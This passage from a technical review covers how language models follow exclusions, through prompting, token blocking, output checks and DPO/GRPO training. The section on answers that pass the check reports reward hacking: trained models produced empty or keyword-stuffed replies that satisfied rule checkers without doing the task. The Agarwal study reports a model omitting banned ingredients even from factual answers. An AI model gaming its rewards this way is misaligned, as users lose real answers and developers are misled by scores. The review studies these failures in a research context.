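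A user's later request sometimes directly contradicts an exclusion. Models can often recognise such a conflict but not mention it. *ConInstruct*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, added contradictory constraints to requests for texts such as emails and travel plans. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 87.3%, which combines the share of conflicts it found with the share of its detections that were correct. But when asked to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o scored 84.9% on detection and answered without comment in 97.5% of cases.

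In the same study, GPT-4o tended to follow the later of two contradictory constraints. It satisfied the original constraint in 87% of cases when nothing contradicted it, in 65% when a contradictory constraint came before it in the request, and in 44% when one came after it. Both constraints were in a single message, so neither was a later change of mind, though the result could look like sycophancy towards the user's latest words.

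A much larger experiment found the opposite for instructions within a single message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models to pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same field. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. With separate messages, the models favored the later one in 16 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. At most 2.9% of the replies flagged the conflict or hedged.

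The two studies used different models and different kinds of instruction, and it is unclear which difference explains their disagreement. Neither result is evidence that models generally favor whatever they read last. When instructions in two messages conflict, following the later one may be correct, as it is under OpenAI's rules if both have the same authority. Following the later instruction is evidence of sycophancy only if the earlier one should still have applied.

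*When Instructions Change* (2026) proposes tracking this by giving each instruction a status, such as active, superseded by a replacement, revoked, expired, or dormant until some condition is met. "No jazz" is superseded if the traveller says "actually, book a jazz brunch", but it remains active if the traveller asks for livelier evenings, because other entertainment can satisfy that request.

Models have trouble with such changes even when the user's latest wish is explicit. In Intent-Eval, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the user rejected a proposed change, and that it also fell, by 5.6 points, when the user accepted one. The revised tasks were about as easy as the originals when the user stated them directly, so their difficulty does not explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat what the user has mentioned as if it were in effect. A model that was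 sycophantic towards the latest message would instead drop a change the user had just rejected, to please the user.

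## Preventing lapses at the time of use

A traveller who wants a plan without jazz can change only what the model reads. A developer who runs the software around the model can also block words while the model writes, or check the reply and request another. None of these methods requires retraining the model, but each addresses only some causes of lapses.

| Cause of the lapse | Remedy | Main limit |
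|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the exclusion | State the wanted result instead | The user has to know what they want |
| The default answer is too strong | Offer a substitute, block the word or check the reply | Blocking covers words, and an idea has many wordings |
| Earlier text primes the excluded option | Replace a failed attempt with a short description | The description has to make clear what to avoid |
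| The exclusion is lost or diluted | Repeat it next to the request | A faulty summary may already have changed the task |
| A later request favours the excluded option | Repeat the exclusion with that request | Some models respond much less than others |

### Saying what to do instead

Prompting guides often advise people to say what they want instead of what they don't want. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". But a longer sample prompt for the same purpose in that guide contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a sample prompt that lists words to avoid, such as "delve" and "leverage". *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends positive targets for quality and prohibitions for hard limits, such as not exposing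 private data.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the advice on software agents in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. An AGENTS.md file holds standing instructions that an agent loads at the start of each session. The researchers added one rule to such files in 86 programming tasks, testing four wordings. The direct version told the agent to add the comment "# @tracked" below the first line of every Python function it wrote or changed. The prohibition read "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". The table shows how often the agents put the comment in every function that needed it.

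| Model | Direct | Direct, with a reason | "If you add or modify ..." | "Never ... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The prohibition did significantly worse than the direct wording for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b. For Opus 5, the difference could be due to chance. All four sentences required the agent to add something, so the experiment tested prohibitive wording but no real exclusion. It also used only one sentence per style. Both direct versions mention the comment first, while the other two describe the function first, so word order may account for some of the gap.

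Word order had a large effect in another experiment. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words. The table gives average compliance for nine models, with eight words as the example.

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words" | 48.2% |
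| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 33.8% |

Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the score by 18 points, almost as much as the 21 points for "avoid". Two results contradict a general rule against negative wording. In a set of 11 models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words" scored 50.1%, compared with 49.5% for the plain instruction. When the task was to produce data in JSON, a strict format, the "avoid" version did best, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive one.

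Zhan and colleagues also asked models to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 44.3% with "avoid", mainly because many more replies left the keyword out. If naming a word next to "avoid" usually brought it back, we would expect extra repetitions instead. But these tests concern quantities, which users can easily request in positive terms, such as "exactly eight words".

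Many exclusions have no positive equivalent. "Only food and museums" keeps jazz out of a weekend plan, but it also rules out parks and river cruises, which the traveller might have enjoyed. A positive version is most useful when the user has a specific substitute in mind. Otherwise, "no jazz, but any other entertainment is fine" states the wish more accurately.

Anthropic recommends explaining the reason for a ban. For example, a prompt that bans ellipses can say that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. In the AGENTS.md experiment, giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Opus 5. A reason may still help a model recognise related cases, such as other symbols that the speech program can't pronounce. The experiment could not show this because it tested only one fixed comment.

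Google warns that a broad ban such as "do not infer" can stop Gemini 3 from doing basic arithmetic, and recommends saying which inferences are allowed. It also advises putting prohibitions at the end of a complex prompt, because the model may drop them if they come too early. This placement advice does not conflict with the finding about word order, because Zhan and colleagues moved a number within one sentence, while Google's advice covers the whole prompt.

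### A test the model applies to its own sentence

Some unwanted habits are easier to detect than to describe. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) describe a system that drafts bids for public contracts and often began its answers by restating the requirement. They told the model to write its first sentence, delete everything that came from the requirement, and start again if nothing specific remained. Two common forms of restatement had each appeared in about a quarter of openings. After the change, one appeared in 2 of 44 openings and the other in none.

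The final prompt also named two other forms of restatement, with an example of each, and 25 of the 26 remaining faults took one of those forms. Yu and colleagues conclude that naming a construction concentrates the faults in it. But they had named these two forms because those were the ones still occurring, so most of the remaining faults would probably have taken those forms even if the prompt hadn't named them.

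A better sign of priming is that an adjective the prompt prohibited appeared 11 times, then 18, then 29 over successive wordings of the ban. A note that named an unwanted term five times led the model to write denials such as "without requiring an X-hosted environment", which brought up a requirement the customer had never asked about. The system ran on an open model with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The developers often changed several things between runs, so the cause of each change in output is uncertain.

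### Making a word impossible to generate

Constrained decoding doesn't rely on the model to obey. It changes the logits before the software picks a token. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

The software sets the excluded token's logit to minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is 0, the token's probability becomes 0 and the others grow in proportion. Suppose "jazz" has a probability of 60%, "museum" 30% and "park" 10%. With "jazz" blocked, "museum" rises to 75% and "park" to 25%.

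Unlike an instruction, blocking works no matter how strongly the context favors the excluded option. But it can't supply a good alternative when none exists, such as when "Paris" is blocked and the user asks for the capital of France.

Many words consist of several tokens, so the software can't always block one word without blocking others. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may consist of "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" would also rule out every other word that begins with that token.

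Blocking a word's other forms can also block unrelated words. For their Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues reduced each forbidden word to its stem and, before the model started writing, blocked every token that began with the stem or was the beginning of it. This removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145. On one card, the forbidden phrase was *per la miseria*, a mild Italian exclamation. The software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including common function words.

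Their other method waits until the model has finished a word:

1. The model writes freely until it completes a word.
2. The software compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems.
3. If they match, it deletes the word, returns to the position of its first token and blocks that token at that position only.
4. The model continues from there.

With this method, *per* and *la* remain available everywhere else, and "cat" is blocked only where it would have led to "catatonic". The drawback is that the method discards text the model has already generated.

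Paech and colleagues use the same idea for whole phrases and sentence patterns, with a ban of adjustable strength. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to its first token and changes that token's probability to

*p*(new) = *p*(old) × 10^(−10*s*)

At *s* = 0 nothing changes, at *s* = 0.1 the probability falls to a tenth, and at *s* = 1 the software blocks the phrase completely. Under a weaker ban, if the model chooses the same token again, the software allows it. A model can then avoid "tapestry" in general but still use it when a user asks for an essay on tapestries.

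The researchers tested the method on Gemma 3 12B with lists of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases. It removed all of them without lowering writing quality, as scored by GPT-5. Blocking tokens instead reduced the quality score to 28 out of 100 with the longest list, because the output became repetitive and incoherent. But going back to rewrite made a text take about 3 to 25 times as long to generate. A ban on one word would interrupt the model much less often.

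Developers who use a commercial model through its API may be unable to do any of this. Backing up requires the model to continue from a partial reply, which Anthropic has not let developers supply since its Claude 4.6 models. OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings for randomness and for viewing token probabilities when GPT-6 is reasoning. But both companies let developers restrict a reply to a fixed structure. With Claude, developers can limit a field to a list of permitted values, so a travel service could use a list of venues with no jazz clubs.

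### Five conditions in the game of Taboo

The Taboo experiment compared prompting and blocking on the same 194 cards. It also tested steering, which changes the numbers inside the model as it writes. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. The last column estimates how useful the descriptions were by giving the share of cards for which the target word's first token was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses given the description.

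| Condition | Obeyed the rules | Target among the ten likeliest guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Ban stated in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% |
| Backing up after a forbidden word | 96.4% | 17.0% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 21.1% |

Both forms of blocking kept out every forbidden word. The remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the software did not block and which was the most obvious word left. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of descriptions under blocking, compared with 3.1% when the prompt stated the ban.

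Reasoning changed which method worked best. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules in 97.4% of descriptions when the prompt stated the ban, but in only 92.3% and 87.1% under the two forms of blocking, where most failures were again uses of the target word. Without reasoning, blocking did about ten points better than the prompt, which reached 72.2%. The reasoning runs also used a setting that penalises tokens already in the text. Depending on the software, this penalty may have applied to the forbidden words in the prompt, so reasoning may not fully explain the higher score. Reasoning did not consistently make the descriptions easier to guess.

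Across both models, human players guessed the target from 38.1% of the blocked descriptions, 31.0% of the steered ones and 23.4% of those written with the ban in the prompt. These percentages imply samples of roughly 63, 29 and 64 descriptions, so the advantage of blocking over prompting could be due to chance. All three rates are far below the players' 85% for descriptions that other people had written carefully. Some of the models' descriptions were fluent but made no sense. For example, under blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of salty liquid, like a tear.

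### Steering internal features

To steer Gemma, Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program trained to break the numbers in a layer into many features that each tend to correspond to one concept. For each forbidden word, they gave the model the sentence "The forbidden word is ..." and recorded which feature responded most strongly. They then averaged the directions of these features (*d*) and, for every token the model wrote, shifted the internal state (*h*) away from that average:

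*h*′ = *h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × *d*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the size of the internal state, and *α* sets the strength and direction of the shift.

The steered model's prompt did not mention the ban, so the fair comparison is with the 34.0% for no ban. Steering raised the log-odds of a description that obeyed the rules by about 0.9, compared with 3 for stating the ban. The researchers did not test steering combined with stating the ban, which might work better than either alone.

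The 55.7% may also make steering look more effective than it is. In the sample that the human players read, 45% of the steered descriptions switched out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6% under blocking and none with the prompt. A description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word. The steered descriptions' good usefulness score is also doubtful, because 31% of them contained an exact forbidden word, which makes a target easier to guess.

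### Why blocked words do not exclude an idea

In the game Taboo, a good player makes others think of a word without saying it or its closest associates. A model that does this well would break a ban on the topic even though it obeys a ban on the words. A longer list of blocked words catches more substitutes, such as "Dixieland" for "jazz", but it also blocks more harmless uses, and models can get around it with small changes of spelling.

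Counting banned forms can mislead, as the bid-writing system shows. In the run where the two common forms of restatement had almost disappeared, a judge model still found that 26 of 40 answers partly or mostly restated the requirement, because the system now used other wordings. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues report the same counts of banned forms but only 13 such answers out of 40, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

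When the excluded option is an action, developers can restrict what the software can do. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with fixed rules, recommends letting the model call only a closed set of operations that read data without changing it. The software rejects any other call. An email assistant with no access to a delete command can't delete anything, whatever it writes. But this works only if the developer can separate the excluded actions from permitted ones. An assistant that has to send customers their own data needs a command that could also send that data to somebody else.

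### Checking the reply and asking again

A check run after the reply is complete can cover the meaning of the whole text. A short program is enough to catch a banned word or software package. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* found that the format of a rule hardly affected compliance, and suggests that outside verification may be more worthwhile than further work on prompts.

If a reply includes an excluded option, the simplest remedy is to discard it and generate another. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a banned letter in 47% of requests when that was the only rule. If every attempt at every request had a 47% chance of success, five attempts would leave only about 4% of requests without a compliant reply. If instead half of the requests succeeded 90% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, the average would be the same, but about 41% of requests would still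 have no compliant reply after five attempts. Regeneration therefore works well for occasional slips but badly for strong defaults. It achieves nothing if the software always picks the most likely token, because an unchanged prompt then produces the same reply.

The amount of computation that retries add depends heavily on the model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random samples, regenerated replies that were malformed or outside the permitted range. On its real-world tasks, Llama 3.2 1B needed another attempt in 68.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in none. These failures were not lapses, but they show that a retry loop may add little computation when the model seldom needs it.

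Telling the model what went wrong can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. *Hybrid AI Patterns* describes an experiment in which a model drafted formal rules from company policies and a program checked them. The model repaired 14 of 15 faulty drafts within two attempts when the error message included the correction needed, and 8 of 15 when it didn't. For the travel plan, "replace Saturday's jazz club with a museum or a restaurant" is therefore probably a better message than "the plan breaks a rule". Mentioning jazz again could prime a small model, but explicit lists of excluded edits helped the larger models in the edit-catalog experiment. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also recommends setting a fixed limit on attempts and stopping early if the same error comes back.

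Language models are poor at judging whether they have followed an instruction. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that checked its own output against length limits was right 68.4% of the time, while a separate checker was always right. But a program can easily measure length. Deciding whether a brass-band parade counts as jazz requires judgment, so the checker will usually be another language model, which also makes mistakes.

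False alarms matter most when lapses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans include jazz, and a judge model catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 45 lapses and about 48 acceptable plans, and it will miss five lapses. If every flagged plan is regenerated, more than half of the regenerations will be unnecessary, and each one makes the user wait longer. A developer who wants to check the whole reply also can't show it to the user while the model is still writing.

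Removing only the unwanted part of a reply takes less work than writing the whole reply again. Anthropic suggests this for unwanted opening remarks, which software can cut without affecting the rest. But deleting the jazz club from a plan would leave Saturday night empty, so the model has to write a replacement. Repairs can also remove too much. Yu and colleagues at first let a final editing step delete claims it classified as unsupported, and on one bid it cut between 40% and 75% of the strongest evidence. They then changed the instructions so that the step could add, rephrase or flag text but never delete it.

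## Training models to respect exclusions

Developers can also train a model to respond more strongly to exclusions, which changes the model itself, unlike prompts, blocking and checks. The main studies of this used open models with no more than about 32 billion parameters. Most of the rules in these studies concerned words, length or format, and none of the studies trained a model on suggestions that a user had turned down.

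### Why examples of good replies teach little

Training on requests paired with good replies is called supervised fine-tuning. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

loss = −Σ (over tokens *i*) ln *P*(token *i* | request, earlier tokens of the reply)

Suppose a training example has a request that says "no jazz" and a reply that suggests a museum for Saturday night. Training on it makes "museum" more likely and everything else less likely, including "jazz", "bowling" and "theatre". The loss doesn't distinguish jazz, which the reply had to avoid, from the other options it didn't mention. If the model would have suggested the museum even without the exclusion, the loss is already low and the example barely changes the model. An instruction to include a specific incident number is easier to learn from, because the model could hardly have guessed the number without using the instruction.

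Exclusions can also be scarce in training data. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, built a training set called VerInstruct, with about 22,000 instructions and an average of 6.2 rules in each. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, took about 5,000 of these instructions and extracted 8,887 rules that a program could check. Of these rules, 31% required some text to appear and 8% banned some text. There were 718 bans, so at most about one instruction in seven could have included such a ban.

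The 8% share is close to the 7% of negative instructions that Basmov and colleagues found in software prompts, so how VerInstruct was built may matter more than the share. A language model read existing answers and wrote rules that those answers already satisfied. A ban written this way excludes something that an ordinary answer had already left out, so following it probably seldom requires a model to depart from its default answer.

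Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* how the company T-Tech trained a model for more than 200 internal applications. They point out that demonstrations contain only correct answers and don't directly train the model to satisfy rules in the replies it generates itself. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changed scores by only about two points on a Russian version of IFEval, a widely used test with 25 kinds of checkable rule. Scores fell for a model with 8 billion parameters and rose for one with 32 billion. The demonstrations also covered other skills, so this is weak evidence about how well demonstrations teach a model to follow rules.

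### Turning a lapse into a training pair

A model can learn more from a good reply if training also shows it a bad one. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, applied this idea to what they call the Pink Elephant problem, in which a chatbot has to avoid one thing (the Pink Elephant) and talk about a named alternative (the Grey Elephant). They made their training data in four steps:

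1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas.
2. Another model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations that led naturally to the chatbot mentioning the excluded one.
3. The same model criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to return to the alternative.
4. Software discarded conversations in which the excluded option came up too early, was missing from the original reply, or was still in the rewritten one.

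The finished set has 162,000 conversations. In the traveller example, a pair would be one conversation with two endings, one proposing a jazz club and the other a museum. In earlier methods, a person or a model usually ranked several replies, which could differ in many ways. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking and treats each revision as better than the faulty reply it replaced.

The researchers trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, its loss is

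loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*P*(revision) / *Q*(revision)) − ln(*P*(lapse) / *Q*(lapse))])

*P* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole reply, and *Q* is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the revision, and the second does the same for the lapse. Their difference is positive if training has favoured the revision. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as that number approaches 1.

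When training starts, *P* equals *Q*, the bracket is 0, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revision and halves the probability of the lapse, the bracket rises to 1.39. The loss is then 0.41 with *β* = 0.5, but still 0.63 with *β* = 0.1. Castricato and colleagues chose 0.5 because a larger *β* lets the loss level off after smaller changes, which keeps the model closer to its original behavior.

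They trained two OpenHermes models, which derive from Llama 2, and tested them on pairs that had not appeared in training. The table shows how often the final reply mentioned the excluded option.

| Model | No ban | Ban in the operator's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
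| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban had no effect on the larger OpenHermes model and may have made the smaller one slightly more likely to do what was banned. After training, both models followed the ban nearly as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the replies. In a sample of 200, its judgments matched one researcher's on 98.5% and another's on 94.5%.

The unchanged rate without a ban suggests that the models learned to avoid something only when told to. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tested options were new to the models. If the models had learned to avoid Nike in every conversation, a test without Nike would not have revealed it. Every instruction also named an alternative, which made it easier to follow than a bare "no jazz". The researchers did not test bans on a whole category or on several things at once.

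Training on preference pairs does not always help models follow rules. When Tsymboi and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to checkable rules, compliance did not improve and replies became about 1.5 times as long.

### Rewards from a program that checks the answer

A verifiable reward is a training signal from a program that checks whether an answer follows an instruction. The model generates its own attempts, so developers do not need to write good or bad replies. Most of these studies use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same request several times, the program scores every answer, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer's weight in training is its advantage:

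advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan with "no jazz" and the model writes 16 plans, only four of which leave jazz out. Those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the four have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest have −0.58. Unlike a demonstration, this comparison isolates leaving out jazz as the reason for the higher reward, at least if the plans are otherwise equally good.

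If all 16 plans omit jazz, or all include it, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. If the model lapses 2% of the time, only about 28% of groups of 16 would contain a lapse. This kind of training therefore mostly wastes exclusions that the model already keeps and those it never keeps. Exclusions it never keeps may be rare, as the repeated attempts in *Inverse IFEval* suggest. Peng and colleagues also found on IFEval that success within 64 attempts was over 20% higher than success on the first.

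### How far the gains carry over

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether models trained in this way also follow new kinds of rule. They wrote 29 kinds of rule for training and another 58 for a test called IFBench, each with its own checking program. A training request combines several rules, and its reward is

reward = Σ (over rules *i*) pass*ᵢ* × multiplier*ᵢ* × weight*ᵢ*

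where pass is 1 if the answer follows the rule and 0 otherwise. The other two numbers let developers make some rules count for more.

The researchers trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on their 29 kinds of rule and the 25 from IFEval. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose rules it had not seen in training. Much of the skill carried over to the new rules, but the model still failed on more than half of the IFBench requests.

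A separate comparison of GRPO and DPO used the same prompts and starting model for both. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). Its advantage was therefore largely limited to the kinds of rule the model had practised.

These scores barely measure whether a model respects exclusions. Only three of the 29 new training rules are plain bans: on full stops, exclamation marks, and a word from the request. The last is the most useful because the model would probably use a word from the request in its answer. IFEval also bans some keywords, but none of the 58 rules in IFBench bans a particular word or topic, so an IFBench score cannot show whether a model would leave out jazz.

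Another experiment suggests that training a model on other kinds of rules doesn't reliably teach it to obey bans. When the researchers removed all keyword rules from training, the IFEval score fell more than when they removed the rules about capital letters or format. Keyword rules include required words as well as banned ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the bans.

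The multi-turn training does not address forgotten exclusions either. In those examples, the model answers a request, and the user then asks for a rewrite that follows a new rule. The rule comes in the last message, so the model never has to keep following it through a long conversation. Still, training on a mixture of these examples and single requests gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the best IFBench results, at 54.8 on single requests and 72.9 on rewrites. Training on single requests alone gave 45.9 and 71.7.

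### Checking what a program cannot

In the VerIF method of Peng and colleagues, code checks an answer's length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges everything else, including style and content. Each gives a score of 1 if the answer follows all the rules it checks and 0 if the answer breaks any, and the reward is the average of the two scores. If a user bans both the word "jazz" and jazz as a topic, a plan for an evening of "Dixieland" could pass the code check, fail the judge and receive 0.5.

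This reward is less informative when there are several rules of one type. If a plan leaves out jazz but has the wrong tone, the judge gives it 0, the same score it gives a plan that breaks both rules.

Training with VerIF raised the IFEval score of an earlier version of Tülu 3 from 68.4 to 84.5. Scores improved on most kinds of IFEval rule, including ones absent from the training data. The training data contained only single requests in English, but results also improved in several languages and in conversations with several turns. The model's score on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows the operator's instructions, rose from 33.2 to 54.7.

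The judge contributed a large part of this. Without it, the score on CFBench, a test with a wide range of rules, was 59 instead of 72. Yet the judge was unreliable. In a preliminary test, it picked the better of two answers in 48.1% of cases when the other broke only rules of style or content, apparently with ties counted as failures. Using code alone, the figure was 13.2%.

### Answers that pass the check but are useless

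An empty reply satisfies every exclusion, whether the user ruled out jazz, walnuts or a software library. If a model is trained only with a checker that looks for excluded items, a good plan that respects the exclusions scores no higher than an empty one, and the empty one may be easier to produce.

Tsymboi and colleagues saw this happen with other rules. During training, the average reward rose while answers became much shorter. In one case, the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies, and an instruction required the lines of the answer to begin with the letters of "EXAMPLE". The model wrote the seven letters, one per line, and nothing else.

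Pyatkin and colleagues describe a long answer with the same fault. The prompt asked about a flower shop's profits and set a list of required words and a minimum length, and the model kept repeating the required words without solving the problem. Training also lowered their Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

Both teams added a second model that scores the quality of the answer. If *V* is the checker's reward, *S* the quality score and *α* a threshold, the final reward is

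- *V* + 1 if the answer passes the check (*V* > 0) and *S* is above *α*
- *V* − 0.5 if it passes the check and *S* is at or below *α*
- *V* if it fails the check

Pyatkin and colleagues used the same threshold for every request. The quality score on AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 for the model trained without the threshold. The two runs differed in other settings, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Tsymboi and colleagues set the threshold separately for each request, at the average quality of eight answers from a larger model. This worked better than the other corrections they tried. Their 8-billion-parameter model followed 80.2% of the rules, up from 76.5% before this training.

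Weng and colleagues instead average three scores: the share of checkable rules the answer follows, a score for requirements specific to the request, and a score for overall quality. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the checkable-rule score to the other two raised its IFEval result from 65.7 to 69.2.

The table compares the three rewards for a request whose only checkable rule is "no jazz". The last column is based on invented quality scores of 0.9 for the good plan, 0 for the empty reply and 0.8 for the plan with a jazz club.

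| Answer | Checker alone | Checker with quality threshold | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, no jazz | 1 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Empty reply | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Good plan with one jazz club | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

Both corrections rank the good plan first. The threshold also ranks an empty reply above a useful plan that breaks the exclusion, which suits a user with a walnut allergy. The average lets quality compensate for a lapse, which may suit a user who merely dislikes jazz.

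### Five ingredients and a blanket habit

Training can also make a model avoid something when nobody has asked it to. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. Agarwal trained the model on up to 900 dishes and tested it on another 100, many from cuisines that were rare in the training data.

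One version of the model learned from demonstrations. To make them, the original model wrote a recipe for each dish, and software replaced every banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Another version learned through GRPO, and its reward was the share of the five banned ingredients that the recipe left out. Recipes that were too short scored zero, so the model couldn't score well by writing nothing. The training prompts didn't mention a ban in either case.

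Agarwal then asked each model which ingredients it would use for a dish, and which ones a professional chef would typically use. The answer to the second question is a fact about cooking, so a model that had learned a rule for its own recipes should still have named the usual ingredients. Agarwal also asked each model to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but the model itself would avoid.

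| Test on 100 new dishes | Before training | Demonstrations | Checker reward | Reward that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five from its own list | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Named at least one for a chef | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Banned ingredients it said it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

Both methods made the model avoid the ingredients in dishes it had not trained on, but mostly by making it omit them indiscriminately. A user with a milk allergy who asked what a traditional dish contains could get a list without the butter. This tendency was stronger after GRPO, contrary to Agarwal's expectation. Agarwal's explanation is that the demonstrations were complete recipes, which preserved some ordinary cooking knowledge, whereas the GRPO reward depended almost entirely on the absence of five ingredients.

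The last row is harder to interpret because the original model had no ban to report, so its score must reflect how readily it names these ingredients. A model that has learned never to write "butter" will also do badly at saying that it avoids butter. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not improve this score, and compliance fell from 90% to 78%.

Agarwal also tried to teach the distinction directly, by rewarding the model for omitting the ingredients from its own list and for including them in a chef's list. Throughout training, whenever one reward rose, the other fell, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere. The experiment had only two runs on 300 dishes, so it does not show that the distinction is impossible to learn.

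Agarwal's experiment differs from the Pink Elephant training mainly in where the exclusion was. Castricato and colleagues put it in the model's instructions and varied what it ruled out, so the model had to read the instructions to know what to avoid. Agarwal's model always had to avoid the same five things and was given no instruction about them, so its blanket habit was a reasonable solution to the task. The experiment therefore shows a risk of training fixed bans into a model, but it is weaker evidence about training a model to follow whatever exclusion a user states.

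### A proposed training set for rejected options

None of these training sets was designed to teach a model to remember what a user has rejected. The following design is an untested proposal based on the studies' results.

Developers would first find each model's defaults by sending a request several times without any exclusion and recording what the model usually suggests. A simulated user would then reject that suggestion, so that the exclusion opposes a strong default and the model's own proposal remains in the conversation. Arbitrary exclusions would be too easy to follow, as the edit-catalog experiment showed. Strong defaults also make a group of attempts more likely to contain both lapses and successes, and GRPO can't train the model without both.

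From each such conversation, the developers would make several versions:

| Variation | Example | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap | An hour of messages about flights and luggage, then a request for the plan | A good plan without jazz |
| Later pressure | "Make Saturday night more exciting" | A livelier evening without jazz |
| Paraphrase of the exclusion | "Jazz really isn't my thing" | A good plan without jazz |
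| Paraphrase of the option | A request for which "a Dixieland supper club" is a likely answer | A plan without it under any name |
| Exclusion lifted | "Actually, which jazz brunch should I book?" | A recommendation of a jazz brunch |
| Exclusion does not apply | A plan for a friend who loves jazz | A plan that includes jazz |
| No exclusion | The same request without the rejection | Whatever the original model would have suggested |

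The training conversations should vary in the length of the gap between the user's exclusion and the model's plan, and some should pass through an automatic summary. If the summary omits the exclusion, the model can't be expected to follow it, so training should score the summary instead of the plan. If some conversations include later messages that press the model to improve its plan, the training set also needs neutral messages of the same length. Otherwise, the model may learn to distrust every request for improvement.

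Research by Pyatkin and colleagues gives some support for training on varied wording. Models trained on a wider range of values than the test used, such as different sentence limits, did about as well as models trained on the same range and often better, while models trained on a separate range did worse. It is unknown whether this also holds for different ways of saying "no jazz".

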